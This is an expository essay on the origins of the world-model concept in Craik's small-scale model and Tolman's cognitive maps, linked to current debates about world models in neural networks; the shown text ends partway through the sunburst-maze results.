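# Craik's small-scale model, cognitive maps and mental models as sources of the world-model concept

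## What is meant by a world model, and three demands on it

A world model is a structure inside a system that represents part of the system's environment. The system may be an animal, a robot or a computer program, and the part of the environment may be a maze, a game board or the streets of a city. In artificial intelligence, the term often comes up in debates about whether neural networks, the learning programs behind chatbots and image generators, build such a structure for themselves or work without one.

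*‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah, take it as obvious that a large language model (a network trained on large amounts of text) contains a world model. Gary Marcus disagrees in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). He argues that every video game has an explicit model of its world, while language models are meant to work without one.

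Part of this quarrel is about the word. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition. It reports that the label is used for programs that plan by predicting the results of their actions, video generators that don't represent actions, and simulators in medicine and climate science. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that generates explorable 3D scenes, calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI. Many of these accounts still share a source in the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. World Labs traces the phrase to him. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer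 and colleagues, 2026) also begin their histories with him.

Three questions help to settle how much of Craik's idea remains in the modern use of his name: whether the model must keep the structure of the thing it models, whether it can run ahead of events, and whether its parts can change and who changes them.

Current definitions differ on these questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares several in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). One requires "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world", which makes running the model forward central. Another requires representations that preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the agent's tasks require. A third, by Yildirim and Paul, which *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also adopts, requires "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things and processes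 in the world. "Efficacious" here means that the representation affects what the system does. None of the three definitions specifies who may change the model.

### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs a number. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

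A network's internal activations are the numbers its units produce while it processes a particular input. Activations change from input to input, while weights usually stay fixed after training. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the usual way to picture activations: a layer with *n* units defines an *n*-dimensional space, and the layer's activity at one moment is a point in that space. The points for different inputs can be close together or far apart, and researchers can ask whether their layout matches the layout of anything outside the network.

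Engineers train a sequence-prediction network to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word in a text, a move in a game or a turn on a route. The training data need not include a picture of the board or a map of the streets. Researchers disagree about whether the network's activations nevertheless come to contain something like a board or a map.

Researchers use a probe, a simple function trained to read a chosen fact about the world from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs where they already know the fact (which square holds a black piece, say), record the activations, fit the function, and then test it on inputs they held back. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the network uses it. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that a powerful probe may have worked out the answer itself from other information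 in the activations. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum.

### States, transitions and the map between them

A state is how things stand at a moment. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, defined it as "any well-defined condition or property that can be recognized if it occurs again", in the wording of *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*. World Labs uses the word more strictly to mean a complete description of every object, position and velocity, which no agent inside the world ever sees directly. Ashby's definition is more useful here because it lets a modeller pick out the features of interest and ignore the rest.

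A transition is the change from one state to the next, with or without an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) expresses it as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), so the next state depends on the present state and the action taken.

A model has states and transitions too, and structure preservation is a condition on how the two sets line up. Let *w* be a state of the world and *T* the world's transition, so that *T(w)* is the state that follows. Let φ be a map that assigns a model state to each world state, and let *T′* be the model's own transition. The model preserves the structure of the world if, for every *w* in question,

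$$\varphi(T(w)) = T'(\varphi(w))$$

The left side applies the world's transition and then finds the matching model state, while the right side finds the matching model state first and then applies the model's transition. If the two results are always the same, the model's states continue to match the world's as both change. Where actions matter, each transition also takes the action *a*, and the condition becomes φ(T(w, a)) = T′(φ(w), a). Real systems seldom satisfy this equation exactly, so in practice we ask how closely it holds, and over which states.

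The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. The four seasons follow one another in a circle, and so do the stations on a circular railway with four stops. If each station is paired with a season, the equation holds, yet nobody would call the calendar a model of the railway. Williams points out that almost anything corresponds structurally to almost anything else under some map. Philosophers who base their theory of representation on correspondence therefore also require the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains why it succeeds at some task. So a representation is an inner state that stands for something outside the system and that the system uses in dealing with that thing.

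### A ring line with four stations

Such a railway might have stations North, East, South and West in clockwise order and trains in both directions. A dial in the driver's cab has a pointer that turns 90 degrees clockwise whenever the train runs one stop clockwise, and 90 degrees back whenever it runs one stop the other way. The map φ sends North to 0 degrees, East to 90, South to 180 and West to 270, and for a clockwise stop *T′* adds 90 degrees. A clockwise stop from West takes the train to North, which φ sends to 0, and moves the model's pointer from 270 to 360 degrees, which is also 0. The results match for the other three stations too.

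The map leaves out the passengers, the weather, the train's speed and the distances between stations. The stations may be two kilometres apart or ten, and the pointer still makes quarter turns. None of this information is needed to tell which station comes next. The dial can also use angles where the railway has places, because structural correspondence, as Williams explains, requires only that the pattern of relations carries over.

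Two other devices serve as comparisons. The first is a label that shows the name of the current station, which a sensor on the platform updates at each arrival. The second is a stored list of past journeys, each recorded as the series of stations the train passed through. In this example, the list covers all twelve trips from one station to another. Every trip between neighbours took the direct link, and every trip to the opposite station went clockwise.

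| Device | Structure preservation | Simulation | Manipulation by the driver | When the East–South link closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Matches states, has no transitions | None | Possible, but nothing follows from it | Still names the station, gives no route |
| List of journeys | Only along recorded journeys | Replay only | Entry by entry | Four of twelve journeys fail |
| Dial with a clutch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two wrong transitions, which one peg repairs |

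The label has a distinct state for each station, so a map φ exists. It has no *T′*, because nothing in the label leads from "East" to "South"; the sensor sets each new value. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does not require a world model to have a *T′*. It asks for a simply readable representation of the present state, with checks against trivial cases, and leaves the effects of actions to future work.

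Simulation means running a model from one state to a later or imagined one before the event occurs. A dial permanently geared to the axle satisfies the equation perfectly but cannot do this, because its pointer never gets ahead of the train. It needs a clutch to disconnect it from the axle. A driver at North can then turn the pointer back three quarter-turns, read off East, and so learn where three stops anticlockwise would lead without going there. A dial can also simulate without satisfying the equation. A worn dial that turns only 80 degrees a stop can still run ahead of the train, but its error grows by 10 degrees each time, and after five stops the nearest mark is the wrong station.

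The Shanghai team describes researchers as divided roughly along this line. Some treat a world model mainly as a tool for understanding, a compact internal state that captures the entities and mechanisms at work, while others judge it by how well it predicts future states of the world. The team puts understanding first and treats prediction as a means to it.

It is harder to say whether the list is a world model. A driver can look up a past journey and read ahead in it, which is a kind of forecast, and in normal service it is as good as the dial's. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) accept a complete record of past actions and outcomes as a valid world model, provided that it comes with a rule for what follows each history. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. Such a record grows with every stop, so it never returns to an earlier state, whereas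 the dial returns to its starting position after four stops. Rosas and colleagues shrink unnecessarily large models with a map that, like φ, respects transitions. On the ring line, such a map would merge all the histories that end at the same station, leaving four states, which are the four positions of the dial.

Now the link between East and South closes. Four of the twelve recorded journeys used it: East to South, South to East, North to South and East to West. The list contains no complete journey that could replace any of them, because nobody had a reason to go the long way round. A driver could split the records into one-stop legs, remove the closed link and join the remaining legs, since the list does contain East to North, North to West and West to South. But then the list and the driver's joining rule together make up the model.

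The dial fails at first too. A train that tries to run clockwise from East now stays at East, but the pointer still moves from 90 to 180 degrees. A train that tries to run anticlockwise from South also stays where it is, but the pointer moves back from 180 to 90. This happens because "at East with the link open" and "at East with the link closed" are different states with different successors, and φ sends both to 90 degrees, so no single *T′* can be right for both. A peg in the rim between 90 and 180 degrees fixes the dial. The pointer now stops there from either side, and a driver who turns it the other way finds a three-stop route from East to South, through North and West, that no train has ever taken. The same peg provides new routes for all four broken journeys. Experimenters do something similar in a detour test, where they block a familiar route to see whether an animal or a network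 can find one it was not trained on.

### Who changes the model

The driver who opens the clutch, turns the pointer, sets a peg and then decides which way to go is manipulating the model to choose an action. If the driver, dial and train count as one system, then the system is manipulating the model, as Craik's idea of trying out alternatives requires. A brain or a network has no identifiable driver. Mitchell notes that models are tools for a user, and that we poorly understand what acts as the user when the model is internal.

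In an intervention, an experimenter outside the system changes one of its internal states and checks whether the output changes as predicted. With a neural network, this means overwriting some activations partway through the computation. Suppose that a loudspeaker on the train announces whatever station the label shows. If an engineer changes the label from "East" to "South" and the loudspeaker announces "South", the engineer has good evidence that the label drives the loudspeaker, which a probe can't establish. But the label can't be run forward, and nothing on the train ever changes it to see what would happen.

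So a successful intervention shows that a system uses an inner state, but not whether it tries out alternatives on that state. A system might also try out alternatives on an inner state that no experimenter has located. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "world model", in which the state of the world can be decoded from the activations, from a strong sense, in which the model must also be coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations. Interventions provide evidence about causal use, and detour tests provide evidence about coherence and generalisation. Even the strong sense, as they word it, does not require the system to alter its own model and compare the results before it acts.

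## Craik's small-scale model, 1943

Kenneth Craik (1914–1945) studied philosophy and psychology at Edinburgh, then worked at Cambridge on vision and, during the war, on gun predictors and other military devices. Behaviourists, who then dominated American psychology, explained animal behaviour by habit and conditioning and rejected talk of representations inside the head. Daniel Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, calls Craik's proposal deeply heretical for its time.

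### Three steps and a definition

In chapter 5 of *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik starts from the power of thought to predict events and divides prediction into three steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry a train first translates the spans, loads and materials into numbers or other symbols. The engineer then reasons from these symbols to others, such as the greatest load the bridge can take. Finally, the engineer translates the result back into events, either by building the bridge to the design or by seeing that the prediction comes true. This gives much the same answer as building the bridge haphazardly and sending a train over it, although the engineer's mind contains no physical bridge.

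In the notation of the ring line, translation is the map φ, inference is the model's transition *T′*, and retranslation goes back along φ from the model to the world. Craik suggests that the brain carries out these three steps physically. The sense organs turn external events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns excite further patterns, and the last of these excite the muscles.

He then defines a model as a physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". He means that the model physically works in the same way as the process, "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", not that it has some non-physical property. So a model only has to resemble the process in the ways that matter for some purpose, and the two need not look alike.

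Craik's examples are machines of his day. An anti-aircraft predictor works out where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds, the gun must aim a kilometre ahead. Designers tested a small model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank before the ship was built. Craik accepts that a model can come before the thing it models. The only logical difference he allows between the two is that the model is cheaper, quicker or more convenient to use.

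### A tide made of pulleys

Craik's most detailed example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a nineteenth-century machine that forecast sea levels. A tide is close to a sum of regular oscillations with different periods. The machine has a pulley for each oscillation that rises and falls at the same rate, and a wire running round all the pulleys adds up their movements.

Two oscillations are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the moon raises and lowers the water in a harbour by 1.5 metres with a period of 12.42 hours, and the sun does so by 0.5 metres with a period of 12.00 hours. If both are at their crest at the start, the height of the water above its average level after *t* hours is

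$$h(t) = 1.5\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12.42}\right) + 0.5\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12.00}\right)$$

At the start, the crests add up to 2.0 metres above average. About six hours later, both oscillations are near their troughs and the water is almost 2.0 metres below average. A tide with this large range, almost four metres here, is called a spring tide (the name has nothing to do with the season).

The sun's oscillation is slightly faster, so it gains 0.42 hours, or 25 minutes, on the moon's in every lunar cycle. To put its trough on the moon's crest it has to gain six hours. That takes 6 ÷ 0.42, or about 14.3 lunar cycles, which is 177 hours or 7.4 days. High water is then only 1.0 metre above average and low water 1.0 metre below, a range of two metres. This is a neap tide. After another 7.4 days the crests coincide again. Every seventh crest of the moon's oscillation gives these heights:

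| Lunar crest | Days from start | Sun's contribution | Height of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | +0.50 m | 2.00 m |
| 7th | 3.6 | +0.02 m | 1.52 m |
| 14th | 7.2 | −0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 21st | 10.9 | −0.05 m | 1.45 m |
| 28th | 14.5 | +0.50 m | 2.00 m |

A machine needs two pulleys to reproduce this harbour's tides. One has three times the stroke of the other, and gears make the pulley with the shorter stroke complete 207 cycles for every 200 of the other. The end of the wire rises and falls as the water does, even though the machine contains no water and none of its parts attracts another as the moon attracts the sea. An operator who turns the crank quickly can read off next month's tides this afternoon.

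The machine's state must specify whether the water is rising or falling, because water half a metre above average could be doing either, and what comes next depends on which. The angles of the two wheels specify this, but the height of the water alone does not. Under the principle Craik calls "unique determination", a symbol, a machine setting or a neural pattern is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing. The dial on the ring line misled its driver in this way when one mark stood for both East with the link open and East with the link closed.

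Craik also expects every model to fail somewhere. He argues that a working model is an analogy, so it must either have properties that the process lacks or lack properties that the process has. The tide predictor does both. An operator can make its tide run in reverse by turning the crank backwards, which the real tide never does, and its wheels take no account of a storm that piles water against the coast. Neither fault matters to a harbour master on a calm day. For the same reason, Craik wants a mechanistic theory of mind to be a hypothesis that people can follow through to find exactly where it breaks down.

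### The sentence that everyone quotes

AI researchers remember Craik for a sentence near the end of the chapter. It begins with the condition that the organism has in its head a "small-scale model" of the world outside and "of its own possible actions".

Craik writes "organism" rather than "person" because he credits animals with the same ability in a more limited form. An animal that can represent danger before it comes can avoid it without "repeated bitter experience". "Small-scale" seems to refer to cost as much as size, since his bridge designer can reject a plan without paying for a bridge or losing a train.

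Craik's model includes the organism's own possible actions, which the tide predictor does not represent. Nobody in the harbour can alter the tide, so a model of it needs only a rule that leads from one state to the next. An animal needs a rule that also takes an action, like S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)) in the previous section. With a model of the world alone, it could foresee what is coming but could not compare possible responses. The towing tank is closer to what Craik wants, because the designer can change the hull and run the test again.

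The rest of the sentence lists what the organism gains. It can "try out various alternatives" and conclude which is best, which means running the model several times from the same state, with a different action each time, and comparing the outcomes. It can also react to future situations before they arise, and use its knowledge of the past to deal with the present and future. These abilities help it meet emergencies more safely and competently.

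Some of these gains are better evidence for a model than others. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell also reacts before the food arrives, but as Daniel Williams points out, a behaviourist can explain this by conditioning alone, without assuming that anything in the dog corresponds to the kitchen. Conditioning does not explain well how an animal makes a good choice among actions it has never tried. Williams once took this ability, which he calls "counterfactual competence", to be what Craik meant by prediction. He now thinks it is only part of what Craik meant, since Craik's posthumous writings also use prediction to explain how the brain copes with the slowness of its own signals. A brain that models a fast sequence of events can have the answer ready before the events end, much as the gun predictor does, without comparing any alternatives.

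Craik therefore makes all three demands of a model: it must keep the relation-structure of the process, it must run ahead of events, and the organism itself must use it to try alternatives. His reason for regarding our nervous systems as modelling the real process is that "they permit trial of alternatives". He shows no interest in intervention by an outside experimenter.

Craik's definition of a model requires less than this. It mentions neither actions nor choice, and the tide predictor satisfies it, so an author can cite it accurately and still leave out most of what Craik wanted the model for. But the definition does concern a process, and a process has transitions. The station label on the train has none, so it would not be a model in his sense.

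### Is likeness too cheap?

Fifteen years before Craik's book, the mathematician Newman (1928) found a serious difficulty in the idea of shared structure. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but nothing about its intrinsic qualities. Newman's paper, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defines precisely what it is for two systems to have the same structure. Their members must pair one-to-one, so that two members of one system stand in its relation *R* exactly when their partners stand in the other's relation *S*. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of every two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

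A relation can be any set of pairs, so given enough objects, we can always choose pairs that produce a required structure. Newman concludes that if we say only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we have said nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

Newman uses an example to answer the objection that a mere list of pairs is not a real relation. He takes four objects named *a*, α, β and γ, and a required structure that joins *a* to each of the other three and joins no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces exactly this pattern, and it is trivial but more than a list. Ruling it out requires saying which relations are important, and Newman sees no way to do that if we know only which things the relations connect.

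The same argument works against a careless version of Craik's idea. We can pair each of 24 successive hours with one of 24 books on a shelf, and say that one book "outranks" another whenever the tide was higher at the first book's hour than at the second's. The shelf then shares the structure of the tide, but we can't use it to predict the tide, because we had to know the heights already to rank the books.

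Craik doesn't discuss Newman in the chapter, but his definition excludes the books because a model has to work, and one book does not bring about the next. The predictor's gears, by contrast, drive the wheels from one position to another. The relation that counts in a working model is the one its own mechanism produces, not one we invent afterwards. Craik is also in an easier position than Russell, because he says at the start of the chapter that he will take the external world and causation for granted. Newman thought that Russell could save his theory only by admitting direct knowledge of a causal relation between unperceived events. Craik wants to explain how an animal predicts the world, and doesn't need to prove from the animal's experience that the world exists.

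Working by physical causes is still not enough. The seasons that matched the ring line's stations have physical causes too, but no prior arrangement ties spring to one particular station. The harbour's operator sets the wheels to match this port and today's tide *before* turning the crank, so the forecast can turn out wrong. If we could choose the pairing after the event, almost any machine would be right. In the brain, Craik's first and third steps might set the pairing in advance, since the senses tie neural patterns to events and the muscles tie them to actions.

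Craik says that likeness is common in nature. For example, a pool empties in much the same way as an electrified cat's fur loses its charge, yet neither process is of any use to the other. He regards such parallels as only the material of symbolism, and says inorganic matter lacks the sensitive receptors and means of communication to exploit them. The closest he comes to finding an inorganic case that does so is a trickle of water from a mountain spring, which smooths a channel for the larger flow behind it.

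This reply seems to me to deal with the bookshelf, but it doesn't explain what a model is *about*. Suppose a tide predictor gives poor results for one harbour and happens to fit another perfectly. We call it a bad model of the first because its operator set it up for that harbour. A brain has no operator, so something else must determine whether a failed prediction comes from a bad model of one thing or a good model of another. Daniel Williams thinks Craik never meant structural likeness to settle such questions of meaning. In defending Craik, Williams treats representation as a relation between a model, a target and a user, and uses likeness to explain why the user succeeds.

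The likeness may also explain less than it seems to. The philosopher Morgan argues that structural representations occur in plants too, so they can't be what distinguishes minds. A causal link through the senses may not reliably fix the pairing, since *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends Newman's objection to every causal theory of perception.

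### What Craik did not have

Craik argued that the brain is well suited to modelling. A pile of bricks can represent the whole numbers only until the bricks run out or the pile falls over, and neither limit has anything to do with arithmetic. A brain only has to produce combinations of active elements, so it can represent a great many processes, including physically impossible ones, as long as they are consistent. Inconsistent patterns would clash, so those representing A = B, B = C and A ≠ C could not all stay active together.

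Craik could not say how a brain acquires the right model. The engineers who built Kelvin's machine knew in advance which oscillations to include, but an animal's brain has no engineer to make that choice. Later in the book, in a passage that Daniel Williams quotes, Craik thought it possible that randomly connected synapses would take on "the required degree of orderliness" through experience. He gave no rule for which connections should change after a failed prediction, and in chapter 5 he expressly declined to commit himself to an account of how synapses work.

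Craik calls the evidence from the brain "scanty". It came from anatomy and from electrical recordings, which suggested that volleys of nerve impulses parallel the stimuli that cause them. This supports the first step, translation, but doesn't show that a brain can run such patterns forward without the stimulus, let alone compare two actions.

Behaviourists objected that an inner representation needs an inner reader as intelligent as the person whose behaviour the psychologist wanted to explain. Craik's mechanism needs no reader as long as one pattern simply excites the next and the last one moves a muscle. But to "conclude which is the best" of several alternative actions, a brain needs a standard for comparing them and a way to apply it, and the chapter describes neither. In his later papers, Craik treats the brain as a regulator that keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood oxygen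 within bounds, which could supply the standard. This view has something in common with the later good-regulator theorem, which ties good control to having a model.

### Was he the first?

Some of Craik's idea appears earlier in *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894), where the physicist Heinrich Hertz wrote that we form images of external things such that whatever follows from the images in thought is an image of what follows from the things in nature. This is almost the equation φ(T(w)) = T′(φ(w)) in words. However, Hertz was describing how physicists form theories and did not propose a mechanism in animal brains.

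The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger held that knowledge beyond the succession and coexistence of sensations consists of useful but imperfect inventions, which he called fictions. He wrote the core of this theory in 1876 and published it in 1911. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, considers it the first explicit general philosophy of modelling. Craik's remark that every model breaks down somewhere fits well with Vaihinger's view. Craik credits the emphasis on prediction to John Dewey and other pragmatists.

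Craik seems to have been the first to claim that animals predict by using physical models in their nervous systems, of the same general kind as the models engineers build. Daniel Williams also thinks this claim was plausibly original. I would also credit Craik with including the organism's own actions, which makes his theory one of choice as well as forecasting. But he was not the first to say that thought works with models, or that its purpose is to predict. Podnieks complains that Craik meant his theory to cover all of science, yet philosophers remember him, if at all, as a forerunner of theories of everyday reasoning such as Philip Johnson-Laird's.

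Craik died in May 1945, aged 31, after a cycling accident in Cambridge. British cyberneticists, who studied control and feedback in animals and machines, thought highly of him. One of them, Grey Walter, met the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1947 and reported that Wiener's group thought along the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Craik had little direct influence on American cybernetics, according to the psychologist Richard Gregory, whom Daniel Williams cites. Much of the work he left unpublished appeared only in 1966, when the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch arranged its release.

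Craik's idea reached artificial intelligence at the field's founding. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested funding for the workshop that gave the field its name. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, based his part on "a model suggested by Craik", whom he took to mean that the brain constructs "little engines" that simulate the environment. In Rochester's version, a situation and a goal call up an engine and suggest an action, the engine predicts the result, and the person acts if the prediction matches the goal. He added that if every reasonable action fails, the engine must be wrong, and the thinker has to try changes to it, some of them random, until it works. This goes beyond Craik's trial of alternatives, in which only the actions vary.

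Marvin Minsky, in his part of the same proposal, hoped for a machine that would build up "an abstract model of the environment" and explore solutions inside it before trying anything outside. This is very close to Craik's small-scale model, but Minsky did not cite Craik there. Podnieks notes that Minsky referred to Craik in later work on models.

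## Tolman's maze experiments and the cognitive map, 1929 to 1948

Craik had very little evidence that animals carry a model of their surroundings. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, spent decades collecting such evidence by running rats through mazes. In a 1948 paper, he called what he thought the rats had learned a "cognitive map". He doesn't mention Craik in the paper, and he came to the idea through a dispute among American behaviourists.

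The dispute was about what changes in a rat as it learns a maze. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat is put at the entrance once a day and wanders into blind alleys until it finds food. Over the following days it takes fewer wrong turns, and eventually it runs straight to the food in a few seconds. Both sides accepted these facts. The stimulus-response school explained them by connections in the nervous system. At each point in the maze, sights, smells and hunger pangs trigger a response, such as a left turn. Learning strengthens the connections that take the rat down the correct path and weakens the others.

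On this view, Tolman said, the brain is like a telephone switchboard that connects calls from the sense organs to the muscles. The comparison was fair to his opponents, since his chief rival, Clark Hull, had himself called the brain an "automatic switchboard" in 1943 (quoted in Delmore, 2025, *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*). Tolman thought the brain was more like a map control room. In his account, it selects among incoming signals and turns them into a tentative map of routes and surroundings, which determines what the rat does.

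Members of the stimulus-response school disagreed about what strengthens the connection between a stimulus and a response. Some thought repetition was enough, because a rat in a maze makes the correct response to the crucial stimuli more often than any wrong one. Others thought the response had to bring food, or meet some other need, soon afterwards. The second theory predicts that rats should learn little in a maze that contains no food.

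### Learning without food

In work published in 1929, Blodgett ran three groups of rats at Berkeley through a six-unit maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every time. The second group found none for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run; on the seventh day, food appeared in the maze. The third group first found food on the third day. The second and third groups hardly improved while the maze was empty, but their errors fell steeply in the days just after they first found food. Blodgett concluded that they had been learning without showing it, and called this latent learning. Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment with a 14-unit maze and larger groups. One group always found food, another never did, and a third found it from the eleventh day on and showed the same sudden drop in errors.

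The repetition theory doesn't explain this result either. If repetition alone had strengthened the right connections on the days without food in the maze, the rats should have run better before the food appeared.

Tolman's favourite experiment of this kind came from the University of Iowa, where Kenneth Spence ran a research programme sympathetic to Hull. Spence and Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left arm. Their rats had already eaten and drunk their fill. Each made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side, and after every run the experimenters moved it to a cage with other rats. They then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite. Tolman took the result from an unpublished manuscript and gives no percentages.

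Each rat had made 14 runs to each side with the same mild reward, so neither repetition nor reward favoured one arm. The rats must have stored what lay at each end and combined it with their present need. This takes some foresight, since the choice depends on what the rat will find at the end of an arm. But a list with two entries, "left, food" and "right, water", would be enough, because the rat need only look up the entry that matches its need. The stored journeys on the ring line gave the same kind of foresight without a model of the line. Tolman conceded that latent learning didn't show how much of the surroundings a rat's map covered.

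### Hesitation and guesswork

Rats at a choice point often stop and look back and forth before choosing a path. The psychologist Muenzinger named this "vicarious trial and error". The name suggests that the rat tries both options in its head, which Craik thought a small-scale model would let an animal do.

Most of Tolman's evidence came from rats on a stand that faced two doors of different shades or patterns. Food lay behind the correct door, and the other was locked. The rats looked back and forth more when the choice was easy (white against black) than when it was hard (white against grey). They began doing this at about the time they started to learn, and did it less once they had learned. Better learners looked back and forth more than poorer ones.

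Rats learning to choose by brightness hesitated more when the choice was easy, whereas people hesitate more when it is hard. Tolman proposed that people know their instructions, while a rat must first discover that brightness matters and position does not, and a large difference in brightness attracts its attention sooner. If he was right, rats that had already mastered the task should hesitate more over the hard choices, and Minium found this in an experiment with six rats. In mazes, rats hesitated most at the difficult junctions, and the poorer learners hesitated most. Tolman supposed that this was because a rat needs no instructions to expect the same path to lead to the same place.

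Tolman concluded that the rat actively selects and compares stimuli. This is a weaker claim than Muenzinger's term for the behaviour, "vicarious trial and error", implies. Both doors are in plain view, so the rat could simply be turning its head to see each one better, without foreseeing anything. Evidence of simulation would have to show that the rat represents the result of a choice while still at the choice point, and nobody could record that in 1948.

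Two other experiments persuaded Tolman that rats play an active part in building their maps. Hudson gave rats a single electric shock as they touched a food cup on a striped pattern. When he put them back in the cage days or weeks later, most avoided the pattern. He noticed that after the shock they seemed to look around for whatever had hit them, so he rigged the cage to make the pattern and the cup drop out of sight at the moment of the shock. Many of these rats did not avoid the pattern the next day, apparently because they had needed to look around after the shock to learn what to avoid.

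Krech gave rats a series of doors to choose from and made the problem insoluble by varying the correct door at random. Individual rats still chose systematically. One might choose almost only right-hand doors for a while, then left-hand ones, then dark ones. Krech called these patterns "hypotheses", and Tolman interpreted them as tentative maps that a rat tries in turn until one works.

Something inside the rat changes when its choices fail, as in Rochester's version of Craik's idea, but Krech's rats tested every hypothesis by walking through a door rather than trying it out in their heads.

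### Strip maps and comprehensive maps

Tolman distinguished strip maps from comprehensive maps. A strip map connects the rat's position to the goal by a single path. A comprehensive map covers more of the surroundings, so the rat can still find its way from a new starting point or by a new route. Either kind can be correct or incorrect.

If one rat has a correct strip map of a maze and another has a correct comprehensive map, both maps lead to the same turn at every junction on the practised route. The two rats can run equally fast and make equally few errors however long the training lasts, because their maps differ only about places and routes that the training never includes. To tell the rats apart, the experimenter has to move the start, close the path or open a new one. Similarly, the list of journeys and the dial on the ring line were equally useful until the link between East and South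 closed.

This is the reasoning behind the detour test, which later researchers also applied to neural networks by closing streets on a map. Tolman and Honzik used a version of it in 1930. They trained rats on three paths of different lengths to the same food, then blocked the familiar route to see whether the rats would switch to an efficient alternative without trial and error. These rats had already run all three paths, so a route they had never taken would have been a more demanding test. There were hints that rats could pass it. In 1929 Karl Lashley mentioned that a couple of his rats had pushed up the cover of a maze near the start, climbed out, run straight across the top and climbed down again at the food.

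Tolman listed four causes of narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much practice on one path, and excessive motivation or frustration. Because too much practice can narrow a map, a failed detour is hard to interpret. The rat may not have learned where the food is yet, or it may have run the old route too often. Unless the experimenter decides beforehand how much training is right, almost any failure can fit Tolman's theory.

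### The sunburst maze

The most famous of these experiments began as an attempt to make the theory more precise. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) admitted that their theory, as usually stated, hardly differed from their opponents'. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that a hungry rat will run down the path it has practised, a stimulus-response theorist can agree and call the expectation a response tendency.

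They therefore proposed a stricter definition. A hungry rat that has been trained on a path to L is put back on that path, but the way is blocked and several other paths are open, one of which points directly at L. If the rat runs down that one, it expects food at L. Under this definition, a successful detour is what "expecting" means, rather than just a sign of it.

They compared the rat to a person who reads that there is bread in the kitchen. This belief isn't tied to any single movement. A hungry person goes to the kitchen from wherever he is, taking a new route if the old one is closed, while a person who isn't hungry may not move at all.

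The training maze had a round table, three feet across, with a short walled alley leading off the far side. The rat crossed the table, went through the alley, turned left, right and right again, and ran down a five-foot path to the food. A 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the food box was the only light in the room. The 56 female rats each made five full runs from the start. The next day, the experimenters blocked the end of the alley, removed everything beyond it and added 18 new paths radiating from the table. Twelve were six feet long. The other six, on the left, were only two feet long because the room was too small.

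The lengths of the training paths show what a rat had to know to pick the right one. Measure in inches from the centre of the table, with distance to the right as the first number and distance straight ahead as the second. The route goes 36 ahead, 18 left, 18 ahead and 60 right:

$$(0,36)+(-18,0)+(0,18)+(60,0)=(42,54)$$

So the food lay 42 inches to the right and 54 inches ahead, about 38 degrees to the right of the alley, and path 6 pointed 40 degrees to the right. A rat that remembered only "left, right, right" could not work out this angle, because it depends on the length of each stretch. Unlike the ring line's dial, a map for this task has to preserve distances and angles, unless the rat can see something that marks the goal.

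Path 12 was the furthest left of the long paths and path 1 the furthest right. Paths 9 and 10 lay on either side of the blocked alley. Three rats did not choose a path within six minutes. The other 53 chose as follows.

| Path | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rats (%) | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 17 |

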